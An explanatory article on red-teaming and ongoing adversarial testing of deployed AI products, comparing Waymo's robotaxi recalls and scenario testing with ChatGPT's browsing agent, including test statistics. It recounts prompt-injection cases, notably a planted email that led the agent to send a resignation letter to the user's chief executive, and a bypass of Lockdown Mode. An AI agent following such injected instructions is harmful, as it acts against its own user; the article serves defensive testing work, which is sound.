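# Routine adversarial testing of deployed AI products and the commercial pressures on it

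## What routine adversarial testing is and why it continues after release

Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail, rather than a measurement of how well it does on average. Routine adversarial testing of an AI product repeats this search while customers are already using the product. The testers are called the red team, and they may work for the company or come from outside. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers.

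Adversarial testing covers the whole product, not just the AI model inside it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that chatbots, self-driving cars and AI agents all consist of one or more models wrapped in many layers of ordinary software. An attacker goes for whichever part is weakest. For example, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that cuts the chatbot off from most outside connections to protect sensitive data. The security firm Check Point got around it through pop-up windows in the feature that previews web pages, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. A red team that only typed questions to the model would probably never have looked there.

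Routine adversarial testing is easy to confuse with several related activities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that yields an average score. An assistant that resists 999 out of 1,000 malicious instructions scores 99.9%, but an attacker who finds the one that works can send it to everybody. Red teams also report a percentage, the attack success rate (the share of adversarial attempts that produce the intended failure), but it depends heavily on how hard the attackers tried. Ordinary quality assurance checks that the product meets its specification when people use it as expected. Monitoring records what happens in real use, so it catches a failure only after somebody has encountered it. In an audit, an outsider checks either the company's procedures or the product's behaviour.

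In practice, red teaming is hard to separate from other kinds of testing. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) places it within the broader field of testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, treats it as one phase of a longer process. CSET also warns that a red-teamed model can still be neither safe nor secure.

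*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to the war games of the early nineteenth-century Prussian army, which used blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners later gave red to the Soviet Union. Computer security took up the idea early. Two US Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, spent March 1972 to June 1973 looking for ways into Multics, a time-sharing operating system, and published the results in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). They found serious holes, although they noted in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that Multics was more secure than its contemporaries. AI developers borrowed the term from computer security.

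### A driverless taxi and an assistant that acts

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Each one starts as a production car with duplicate braking and steering actuators, so it can still stop if one set fails. Lasers, radar, cameras and microphones feed an onboard computer, whose software works out what is around the car and drives it. Staff can send the car information or directions from a distance, but Waymo (2020) states that they do not drive it remotely. The system works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions Waymo designed it for. If a part breaks or the car leaves those conditions, the software has to bring it to a safe stop without help.

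Waymo updates its taxis by changing the software, testing it and installing it across the fleet. In the United States, such an update can also be a safety recall. One recent recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked the officer from view and a collision followed. Waymo finished installing the correction on 6 November 2026 and filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

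The other running example is the version of ChatGPT that can browse and act. OpenAI launched these features in October 2025 in its own browser, Atlas, then shut Atlas down in August 2026 and moved them to an extension for Google's Chrome (International Business Times, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*). The user types a request, and a language model reads the page and picks an action, such as clicking or entering text in a form. The software performs the action, the model reads the result, and the loop repeats until the task is done. With the right permissions, ChatGPT can do this on sites where the user is already signed in, including email.

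An AI model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as input, and nothing reliably separates instructions from information. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in material the system reads, to make it act against its user or operator. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the company's own testers planted an email telling the assistant to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant came across the planted email and sent the resignation letter.

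Updates to the assistant are less visible than updates to a taxi. OpenAI can replace the model with a retrained one, rewrite the safety instructions sent with each request, or change code on its servers, often without the user installing anything. The company had already rolled out a retrained model to every Atlas user by the time it published the resignation demonstration.

### Why one round before launch is not enough

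A test result is evidence about the version that was tested. The release candidate is the exact version a company proposes to release, including its settings and safeguards. Waymo's approvals likewise cover a specific configuration for a specific use in a specific domain. When the software changes, some of the evidence no longer applies. Engineers can often see which parts of hand-written code a change affects, but retraining a model changes numbers throughout it, and nobody can tell from those numbers which behaviours have changed. Testers therefore run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version to see whether anything that used to work has broken.

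Fixes also need adversarial testing. Waymo issued an update in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the update failed, and most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

A product's surroundings can change even when its software does not. A construction crew can close a lane overnight on a road the car handled well the day before. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that since late 2025 the taxis have had trouble with freeway closures, flooded streets in Georgia and Texas, a power outage in San Francisco, and traffic around that city's Fourth of July fireworks. Waymo acknowledged in 2020 that nobody can test every conceivable scenario, but road works are a common one. The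 assistant's surroundings are the websites and accounts it can reach. Its move from Atlas to Chrome, where the extension's store listing shows about 7 million users, changed those surroundings considerably, so old test results can't be assumed to still apply.

Some people also want the product to fail. Anyone building a malicious web page has every reason to study ChatGPT for weaknesses, whereas road crews don't study Waymo's software that way. In the month Atlas launched, users were already posting working attacks, according to Fortune (2025). In one, a button on a web page silently replaced the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link. Attackers can also learn from a patch what to avoid next time. Sinha and colleagues add that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, whereas a small code change often fixes an ordinary software bug. OpenAI writes that prompt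 injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It also claims to be finding new attack strategies internally before they appear in the wild. That may be true of the attacks it has in mind, but nobody outside can check the claim, and in the Lockdown Mode case OpenAI patched the hole after outsiders had found it.

Majumdar and colleagues object that testing finished products misses the purpose of red teaming, which was to challenge a plan before anyone built it. This seems a fair criticism of companies that test only at the end. But in the same paper they accept that no amount of testing before release will anticipate everything, and they call for monitoring and evaluation to continue afterwards.

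### The test cycle

Put in order, the work looks like this:

1. Choose the failures to look for. A taxi company might pick "enters a closed lane"; the maker of an assistant might pick "sends a private document to a stranger".
2. Generate tests. Waymo, in a 2020 post about its closed course on a former air base, describes taking scenarios from crash databases, from odd events its drivers had met and from staff suggestions. One has a person stepping out of a portable toilet into the street. Engineers then run hundreds of variations in simulation. For its assistant, OpenAI trained a second language model to write the hidden instructions.
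3. Score the results against an acceptance criterion, a condition that the company fixes in advance. For a taxi this may involve a reference driver, which is a model of a competent, attentive human. For an assistant it may be a ceiling on the attack success rate. Either way the company needs enough trials for the score to mean something.
4. Decide on release. This is the release gate, the point that a release candidate must pass before it reaches the public. Some companies set out their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
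5. Widen use in stages. In a staged rollout a company starts with a small share of users or places and goes further only if results hold. Waymo's practice in a new area, as of 2020, was to begin with human drivers, go on to automated driving with a trained operator on board, and only then remove the operator.
6. Watch the product in use, and collect reports from staff, customers and the public.
7. Fix what turns up.
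8. Retest, both for the failure in question and for anything the fix may have broken.
9. Submit the process, the product or both to an outside audit, and start again.

In practice, several versions may be at different steps on the same day, and an audit can come at any point. Waymo's post calls testing a "never ending feedback loop", and the company's troubles in 2026 suggest that the hard part is making corrections that work. After its taxis drove into freeway construction zones in April and May, Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles and took corrective action. In November three of its taxis entered an active closure on US Route 101, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work.

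### The people involved and what a delay means to them

Developers both build and repair the product. A delay gives them time to repair it properly but holds up whatever they were supposed to build next.

The red team gains most obviously from extra time, since more searching finds more failures, but a finding that stops a launch makes the team enemies. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) found that military red teams can fail because they get too close to the organisation and lose their independence, or because they are so far from the decisions that nobody listens. Neither problem is specific to weapons. The board recommended "top cover", meaning backing from senior people who make sure the findings get a serious hearing. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes organisational resistance and inertia that made red teaming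 of generative AI less effective. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it, more than half of them with under a year's experience. Seventeen interviews cannot establish how common the problem is, but the paper also cites earlier research on AI ethics staff, which found that launch pressure crowds out ethical concerns and that raising one can put the employee at personal risk.

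Executives usually make the release decision. Waymo's Safety Board, for example, includes leaders from safety, engineering and product. Such leaders answer for both the revenue lost to a delay and the harm caused by a bad release. The lost revenue weighs more heavily when they decide because it is visible and immediate, while nobody gets credit for an accident that doesn't happen.

Outside testers include security firms, academics and curious users. A launch delay does them little harm, and publishing a flaw builds their reputation. But they may have to delay their own publication, because the custom in computer security is to tell the maker first and wait for a repair. Sinha and colleagues think that AI flaws without a known fix may call for longer waits. Auditors are in a more awkward position, because an unfavourable opinion can delay a launch by the company that pays them.

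Regulators tend to be cautious because they earn nothing from a launch and take some of the blame for injuries. But caution can also cause harm, at least in principle. Waymo's 2020 paper cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, arguing that holding back self-driving cars until they are nearly perfect could lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths over many years. Waymo has an obvious interest in that argument, but it has some merit, given how many people human drivers kill. It assumes that the cars waiting for approval are already safer than the drivers they would replace. It also concerns delaying a whole technology for years, so it has little bearing on whether to delay one release candidate for another two weeks of tests.

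## Planning the tests: which failures count and how many trials are needed

A worry such as "the taxi might drive into roadworks" or "a web page might hijack the assistant" is too vague to test. A tester has to decide which harm to look for, what might trigger it, how widely the conditions can vary and what result counts as a pass. Those choices also determine how many trials the company needs, which is often many more than people expect.

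### From a worry to a test

Waymo's freeway failures in the spring of 2026 show why the details of a test matter. In its filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes two different failures. In April its taxis drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. On 18 May seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo says that in May the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A test in which a car approaches a closed ramp on an otherwise empty road would have been unlikely to find the May failure.

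*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how Waymo argues that its service is safe enough, describes the chain of events that leads to harm. A triggering condition, such as a row of cones and a lorry braking in the next lane, produces hazardous behaviour, such as the car crossing the cones at speed. Harm follows only if somebody is exposed to the danger and nobody can bring the situation under control in time. In a closed lane, that depends on whether a crew is at work and whether the car can still stop.

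The same chain applies to the assistant. The trigger is hidden text on a page that the assistant opens during an ordinary task for the user. The hazardous behaviour is that the model treats the text as a request from the user. Exposure depends on whether the assistant is signed in to an account with anything worth stealing. Control depends on whether the software asks the user to confirm before it sends anything.

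| | Closed freeway lane | Web page with a prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car travels at speed where people are working | The assistant sends a private document to a stranger |
| Trigger | Cones close a lane while another hazard pushes the car towards it | Hidden text tells the assistant to email a file |
| Range of conditions | Cone spacing, signs, light, rain, speed, traffic | Wording and position of the text, the user's task, open accounts, permissions |
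| Pass mark | No entry to the lane when the car has a safe alternative | No document sent, and a ceiling on how often the assistant starts to comply |

A row in that table is still too general for a computer to run. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) uses three levels of detail that German researchers had worked out earlier. A functional scenario describes a situation in ordinary language, such as a car meeting a closed lane on a freeway. A logical scenario gives each variable a range, such as cones 5 to 15 metres apart and a car travelling at 45 to 65 miles per hour. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and software can produce thousands of them from one logical scenario.

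Choosing the ranges therefore takes most of the judgement. If the tester assumes that crews never place cones more than 15 metres apart, a million simulated runs will reveal nothing about a site where the cones are 20 metres apart.

### Where the product has to work, and who is attacking it

For a taxi, the operational design domain sets the outer limits of those ranges. The recall covered only cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. European rules tie the tests to the domain by requiring a manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the risk that remains within it (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, *Risk Management Core*, 2024). A company that adds freeways to the domain therefore has to pass new tests.

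Construction zones need testing even if they are declared outside the car's domain, because a car can't stay out of a place it doesn't recognise. Waymo's remedy combines new software, which recognises freeway construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one, with operational changes that help keep cars away from planned closures. A tester has to check both that the car copes inside its domain and that it notices when it is about to leave.

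The assistant's domain is the set of websites it can open, accounts it can use and actions it can take. Testers also need a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, what they can access, what they know and how many tries they get. A plausible threat model for the injected page has an attacker who can publish pages and send emails but cannot get into OpenAI's servers or the user's computer. The attacker wants documents and has a ChatGPT account to practise on. Leaving out the practice account would make the tests far too easy to pass, because the tester would assume that the attacker has to guess which attacks work.

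Threat models matter less for the closed lane, even though someone might move the cones deliberately. The car industry has a separate standard for deliberate attacks, ISO/SAE 21434, but Favarò and colleagues put malicious triggers into the same chain as innocent ones. This seems sensible, because a worker in the closed lane is in the same danger whoever moved the cones.

### Grading the harm and setting the pass mark

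None of the thirteen closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Testers grade failures by potential harm, because grading by actual harm would give all thirteen a score of zero. One common tool is the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). Researchers have used records of real crashes to estimate how likely each grade of injury is for a given type of collision and change in speed, and testers can use these estimates to grade simulated crashes.

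ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, has a coarser severity scale, from S0, which Myers and Saigol describe as cosmetic damage, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. It combines severity with exposure and controllability to determine how much care each hazard requires.

Because a scale based on injuries doesn't work for failures such as a leaked email, a company could instead grade the assistant's failures by what the attacker gains, how many users one attack can reach and whether anyone can undo the damage. Giving a misleading summary of a web page would then rank well below sending a resignation letter to the chief executive.

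Myers and Saigol distinguish two kinds of pass mark. The system must never break a prescriptive rule, so a single violation fails the whole system. A risk-based rule tolerates a bad outcome if it is rare enough, so one test cannot show whether the system passes. Even "never enter a closed lane" may need exceptions, because a car that swerves through the cones into an empty lane to avoid a pile-up may well be doing the right thing. Waymo's software appears to have entered closed lanes too readily to avoid other hazards, so the pass mark has to state which hazards justify crossing the cones. Comparing the system with a reference driver avoids the need to write some of these rules, but someone then has to check that the reference driver is good enough.

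For risk-based rules, Myers and Saigol set a limit per encounter by dividing the tolerable rate of harm by the rate at which the vehicle meets the scenario. In an invented example, a regulator tolerates one life-threatening outcome from closed lanes per 10 million hours of driving, and a taxi meets a closed lane once in 1,000 hours. The taxi may then cause such an outcome in at most one encounter in 10,000. The limit applies to outcomes of a given severity or worse, because otherwise a crash would not count as a failure under the rule on safety margins.

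### What the standards require

Waymo's cars could enter a closed lane without anything on them breaking. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers such dangers. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that the standard covers two sources of trouble: specification insufficiencies, where the designers described the desired behaviour incompletely or wrongly, and performance insufficiencies, where the system is not capable enough for its operational design domain. Waymo's explanation could fit either, because wrong priorities sound like a flaw in the specification and failing to recognise the construction zone sounds like a lack of capability.

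ISO 21448 requires the company to define acceptance criteria, and it uses the term "validation target" for the value that shows whether the product meets one. In the invented example, the criterion would be at most one life-threatening outcome in 10,000 encounters, and the validation target might be 30,000 simulated encounters without such an outcome. The standard leaves these numbers to the company, which has a good deal of freedom in setting them because, as Salem and colleagues note, there is no common understanding of what level of risk is reasonable for automated driving.

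UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case and requires the company to identify and document the relevant hazards. Salem and colleagues turn this into a hazard log that records how far the company has dealt with each hazard. UL 4600 also calls for estimates of the probability of an incident, and of the confidence in that probability, across the whole causal chain. A result from the closed-lane tests would support one small claim in the safety case, for example that the taxi recognises lane closures throughout its domain. Waymo judges a release against twelve acceptance criteria, so no single test decides whether it is approved.

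People tend to write safety cases after the fact and include mostly the favourable evidence, a well-known weakness that Favarò and colleagues acknowledge. Writing down the hazard, the ranges and the pass mark before anyone runs a test takes little effort and helps limit this. It would work just as well for the assistant, although neither standard was written for chatbots.

### How much a clean run proves

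Suppose that a product fails with the same probability *p* in every trial and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the others. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

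*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* ≈ 3 and the upper bound is about 3/*n*. After 100 clean trials, a tester can rule out failure rates above roughly 3%. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, which is the basis for the earlier validation target.

Myers and Saigol show how quickly the number of trials needed can become unmanageable. They take a limit of one severe outcome per 10 million tests and suppose that a car gets through 10 million simulated tests without any. This does not show that the car meets the limit, because a car exactly at the limit would do the same 37% of the time. Showing that would take about 30 million tests without a severe outcome. Two severe outcomes in 10 million tests would not prove that a car is unsafe either, because a car exactly at the limit would have two or more about 26%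 of the time. With zero to two severe outcomes in 10 million tests, the verdict therefore depends on whether the company has to prove that the car is safe or the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous.

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The study calculated that self-driving cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. Dividing 3 by the American rate gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

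That is the best case, in which nobody dies. With one death, the upper bound rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing the cars are 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, would take about 11 billion miles, or five centuries for the same hundred cars. They concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

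*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations of this kind use the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the bell curve. It has little effect on the 11 billion, because the cars would have nearly a hundred deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to be reasonably accurate. But it matters for a car that is much safer than human drivers. For an 80% improvement, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, which cannot be right, because even a car with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

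Waymo's fleet has since driven about this distance. The estimated death rate for 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles (Truck News' *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025*), which lowers the requirement to about 272 million miles, and Waymo reports over 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. That total doesn't establish that the cars have passed. The 3/*n* rule applies only if nobody died in a crash involving them. The national rate also includes motorcycles and country roads. And Waymo drove those miles with many versions of its software, whereas the calculation assumes a single failure rate. The company also needed paying passengers and years of service to accumulate the miles, so the result came far too late to help with the original release decision.

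Testing for less serious harms takes much less driving. For reported injuries, Kalra and Paddock's figure is 3.9 million miles without one, or about two months for the hundred cars. Myers and Saigol suggest watching minor failures, such as lost safety margins, when serious ones are too rare to count. This assumes that the two rise and fall together. They often do, but a car that has almost no minor bumps and occasionally drives into a construction zone would look safer on this measure than it is.

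### Repeated attempts

An attacker can keep trying until an attempt works. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one works is about 63%. That chance reaches about 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299.

This makes a 1% attack success rate much less impressive than it sounds. Publishing a hundred web pages costs almost nothing. To keep the attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts below 5%, a company would have to reduce the rate per attempt to about 0.05%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take nearly 6,000 trials without a successful attack. If the attacker can make 10,000 attempts, the rate must be roughly a hundred times lower and the number of trials roughly a hundred times higher, so the threat model needs to include the number of attempts.

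If the software blocks an account or a website after a few suspicious requests, the attacker gets fewer tries. However, an attacker who practises on their own account may need only one try against the victim.

### Comparing two versions

Testers often want to know whether an update has made things better. Say that the old version of the assistant obeys 2% of injected instructions and the new one 1%. The usual convention is to accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and to ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of trials for each version is then:

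*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the significance level for a change in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the power. With 2,300 trials each, the tester would expect about 46 failures from the old version and 23 from the new. The gap between the two counts varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 8. The expected gap of 23 is about 2.8 standard deviations, which is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84.

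With only 500 trials each, the expected failure counts would be 10 and 5, and the test would miss the improvement roughly three times in four. Finding no difference in a test of that size is therefore very weak evidence that none exists. The test could also miss an update that doubles the failure rate, so a regression test with a few hundred trials can easily fail to detect a serious deterioration.

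Products also become harder to test as they get better. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes about 200 trials of each version, but detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 23,500. Kalra and Paddock found the same problem with self-driving cars.

Running the same attacks against both versions can save a lot of work. In the best case, where every attack that succeeds against the new version also succeeded against the old one, about 800 attacks would be enough. But if the developers used those attacks to build the fix, good results may only show that the fix works on them. The tester should also set the number of trials beforehand, because someone who checks the results daily and stops as soon as the new version is ahead will declare success too often.

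### Why testers and users meet different failure rates

A red team deliberately seeks out situations where a product is likely to fail, so its failure rate can be much higher than the rate users experience. To estimate the users' rate, the tester has to multiply the failure rate in each situation by how often users meet that situation, then add up the results. If a taxi enters the closed lane in 20% of the hardest simulated cases, and one freeway trip in 10,000 includes a closure that hard, these cases add one failure per 50,000 freeway trips. Importance sampling, a method of testing rare situations more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards, relies on this kind of reweighting.

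It works less well for the assistant because nobody knows the weights. Malicious pages may be very rare during the test, but once somebody finds one that works, they have every reason to publish thousands. Users then encounter the failure far more often, although the product has not changed. The red team's figure can also be too low if real attackers are more skilled or more patient. An attack success rate is useful for comparing versions under the same attacks, but I would not read it as a forecast of how many users will be harmed.

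Another problem is that an average can hide a serious weakness in a situation that makes up a tiny share of the miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over its 270 million miles, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Those averages may well be right, and the cars may well be much safer than people overall. But the April and May freeway events fall within that period and don't count against the record, because nobody crashed. The figures are also of little use for judging freeway safety, since Waymo has compared its crash rates with those of people driving on surface streets. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the data come only from urban roads that the company had mapped in advance.

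A change in the mix of situations can also change the average even if the driving stays the same. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a self-driving service in San Francisco that began in areas where the crash rate was below the county's average. After its commercial launch, the service moved into busier areas, and the expected crash rate rose to over 30% above the county's.

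The assistant's overall failure rate could obscure a weakness in the same way. Suppose the assistant completes a million tasks and leaks data in 50 of them, a failure rate of 0.005%. If all 50 leaks happened in the 200 tasks that involved a shared calendar, the rate for those tasks is 25%. A tester who reports only the overall rate would not show developers that the leaks are concentrated there. Testers should therefore report results by situation and run enough trials in each dangerous one.

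### When trials are not independent

All of this arithmetic assumes that trials are independent, and in tests of AI products they often aren't. The seven taxis had the same kind of software and all drove between the cones on the same day, 18 May. Counting them as seven separate pieces of evidence about how often the cars fail would be a mistake, because whatever misled one probably misled the others.

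Clean results can mislead in the same way. Suppose a tester simulates 50 construction sites 20 times each, with no failures in 1,000 runs. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if the car always does the same thing at a given site, the tester has effectively run only 50 trials, and the bound is 6%. Small changes to the weather or traffic make the runs somewhat more independent, though usually not completely. Adding new sites is generally better than repeating old ones.

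The 1% in the earlier example of the assistant could mean two things. A language model can respond differently to the same page each time, so an attack might have a fresh 1% chance on every visit, in which case the 63% is correct. Alternatively, one page in a hundred might work every time and the other 99 never. An attacker who showed the same page a hundred times would then still have only a 1% chance, while one who tried a hundred different pages would have about the same 63% as before. The second possibility is worse for users as a group, because a page that works will work on all of them. A tester can tell the two apart by repeating each attack several times and reporting the results for each attack separately.

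Attackers can also see how the assistant responded to a failed injected instruction and rewrite it, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. If so, the 63% is an underestimate, and testers have to let the red team adapt too to get a realistic figure.

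## Testing self-driving cars against rare and hostile situations

Developers of self-driving cars can't test their cars by waiting for a child to run out from behind a van, so they stage such events with dummies, simulate them, or use software to search for them. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes one of the company's methods in unusual detail.

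The method covers emergencies that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light. It leaves out sensor failures and trouble the car gets into by itself, so it would not have covered the taxis that drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo relies on other tests for those cases.

### Where the scenarios come from

Waymo's engineers first list the types of road user, where each starts and ends up, what each does, and the signs, signals and road layout. They then combine these and discard combinations that cannot produce a collision, such as two oncoming vehicles that both turn right. They also discard anything outside the operational design domain.

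Waymo's engineers next compare the result with national crash databases to see whether any known type of crash is missing. Police reports contain little about the seconds before a crash, so the engineers also use dashcam video and studies of ordinary people's driving to help them choose realistic speeds and accelerations. They then add conditions that could make a situation harder, such as a steep hill, low sun or a parked vehicle blocking the view.

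Waymo adapts its existing library of test scenarios when it enters a new city. When it prepared to run driverless taxis in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it took the scenarios from Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, dropped the roundabouts and added light-rail crossings. It then used recordings from cars with test drivers to find other ways the new areas differed from Chandler. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times more common in San Francisco than in Chandler, so the engineers wrote scenarios in which someone suddenly leaves a crowd and enters the road. Scooter and skateboard riders passing close to the car at speed were 17 times more common in the new areas. The old library included riders who stayed on the road or the crossing, but few who suddenly swerved off a crossing.

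The new library had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. To find gaps in the library, Waymo reviewed 419 emergencies from its road tests in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation without the takeover ended in a collision. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) had used the same "what if" simulations to count the collisions that test drivers had prevented.

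The library had no matching scenario for 106 of the 419 events, or 25%. Nearly half of the missing events involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways. Waymo added scenarios to cover the gaps. Kusano and colleagues point out that the library already covered most events, but one in four is a lot to miss after more than ten years of road testing. The paper doesn't repeat the count after the additions, so it doesn't show whether the gaps were closing.

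### Staging an emergency and simulating it

Most scenarios start on a closed test track, where drivers and pedestrians act them out around a Waymo car that records them. They rehearse with only one participant moving at a time. They also mark the point by which the car must brake and a line that nobody else may cross. When a scene is too dangerous for people, mannequins take their place.

The engineers then replay the recorded sensor data to the car's software in a simulator. They can move the other road users or change their speeds, so that a comfortable pass on the track becomes a near miss. According to Waymo (2022), simulating thousands of scenarios takes hours, while running them on the track would take months or years. The engineers simulate the entire scene, including the sensor readings, for high-speed crashes and for vehicles the track does not have, such as trams.

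Recorded data preserve the noise the software faces on the road. Some simulators instead give the software a perfect list of everything around the car. A car that brakes late on the street because it mistakes a scooter rider for a pedestrian would do well in such a simulator. Waymo's simulator also delays each part of the software by an amount near the slow end of what the company has measured on the road, because the simulated car would otherwise react too quickly.

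### How a release candidate passes

The release candidate's results in each scenario are compared with those of a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". NIEON is a model of a sober, alert person who is always looking at the danger. Waymo counts two things for both drivers:

- **Collisions.** The count leaves out impacts that only affect the rear of the car and impacts while it is stationary.
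- **Serious injury events.** These are collisions in which the estimated chance of an injury of grade 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale reaches a threshold. The threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

A car that avoids a pedestrian by braking so hard that the vehicle behind hits it would therefore count as having avoided a collision. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that they do not estimate the risk of such follow-on crashes, because doing so would require predicting how other people react.

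Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 safety groups by the type of conflict and who else is involved. It also forms two larger groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. The release candidate must do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in every group. For example, if NIEON collides in 40 of a group's 370 scenarios and the car collides in 38, the car passes, even if NIEON avoided some of the collisions the car had. But good results around lorries cannot make up for poor results around cyclists.

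Waymo does not require the car to outperform NIEON in every scenario, partly because NIEON has an unfair advantage. The simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turns out best for NIEON, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

The candidate for San Francisco and Phoenix passed, but the paper gives no results for individual groups, so readers cannot tell by how much. The margin matters because the simulator's results vary between runs. Waymo ran the same software about ten times and found that the collision score usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in a group. With 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, the average group has about 370, so 1.5% is five or six collisions. The car in the example passed by only two, so it could easily fail on another run.

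Waymo also checks whether each group of scenarios can be used to distinguish good driving from bad. It speeds up and slows down NIEON's reactions and tests whether the collision rate changes by more than chance would explain. If the rate doesn't, the engineers add scenarios. For the same reason, they see little point in adding many scenarios that NIEON handles easily. This makes sense for comparing a car with a person, but self-driving cars sometimes fail at things people find easy, such as staying out of the closed freeway lanes. Waymo looks for such failures in other ways, including "simulated deployments", which run new software through large amounts of recorded driving.

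### What NIEON can and cannot judge

People react faster to some emergencies than to others, so a fixed reaction time would be unrealistic. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that NIEON's clock starts when events depart from what the driver expected. If the surprise comes suddenly, NIEON reacts quickly, and if it builds gradually, NIEON takes longer. The formula is a straight line fitted to data from human drivers:

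response time = intercept + slope × time the surprise takes to build

Waymo makes the test harder by lowering the intercept. Taking off 0.2 seconds lets NIEON start braking about 2.7 metres sooner at 30 miles per hour. Waymo requires faster reactions in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists than in those with vehicles. It says it tightens both targets over time, but it still decides how demanding its own test is.

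The main published result comes from Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler and put Waymo's software, then NIEON, in place of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. In 16 simulated conflicts, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. Scanlon and colleagues all work at Waymo. A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be luck, but the software did at least as well as NIEON on injury risk in all 16 conflicts, which is somewhat better evidence.

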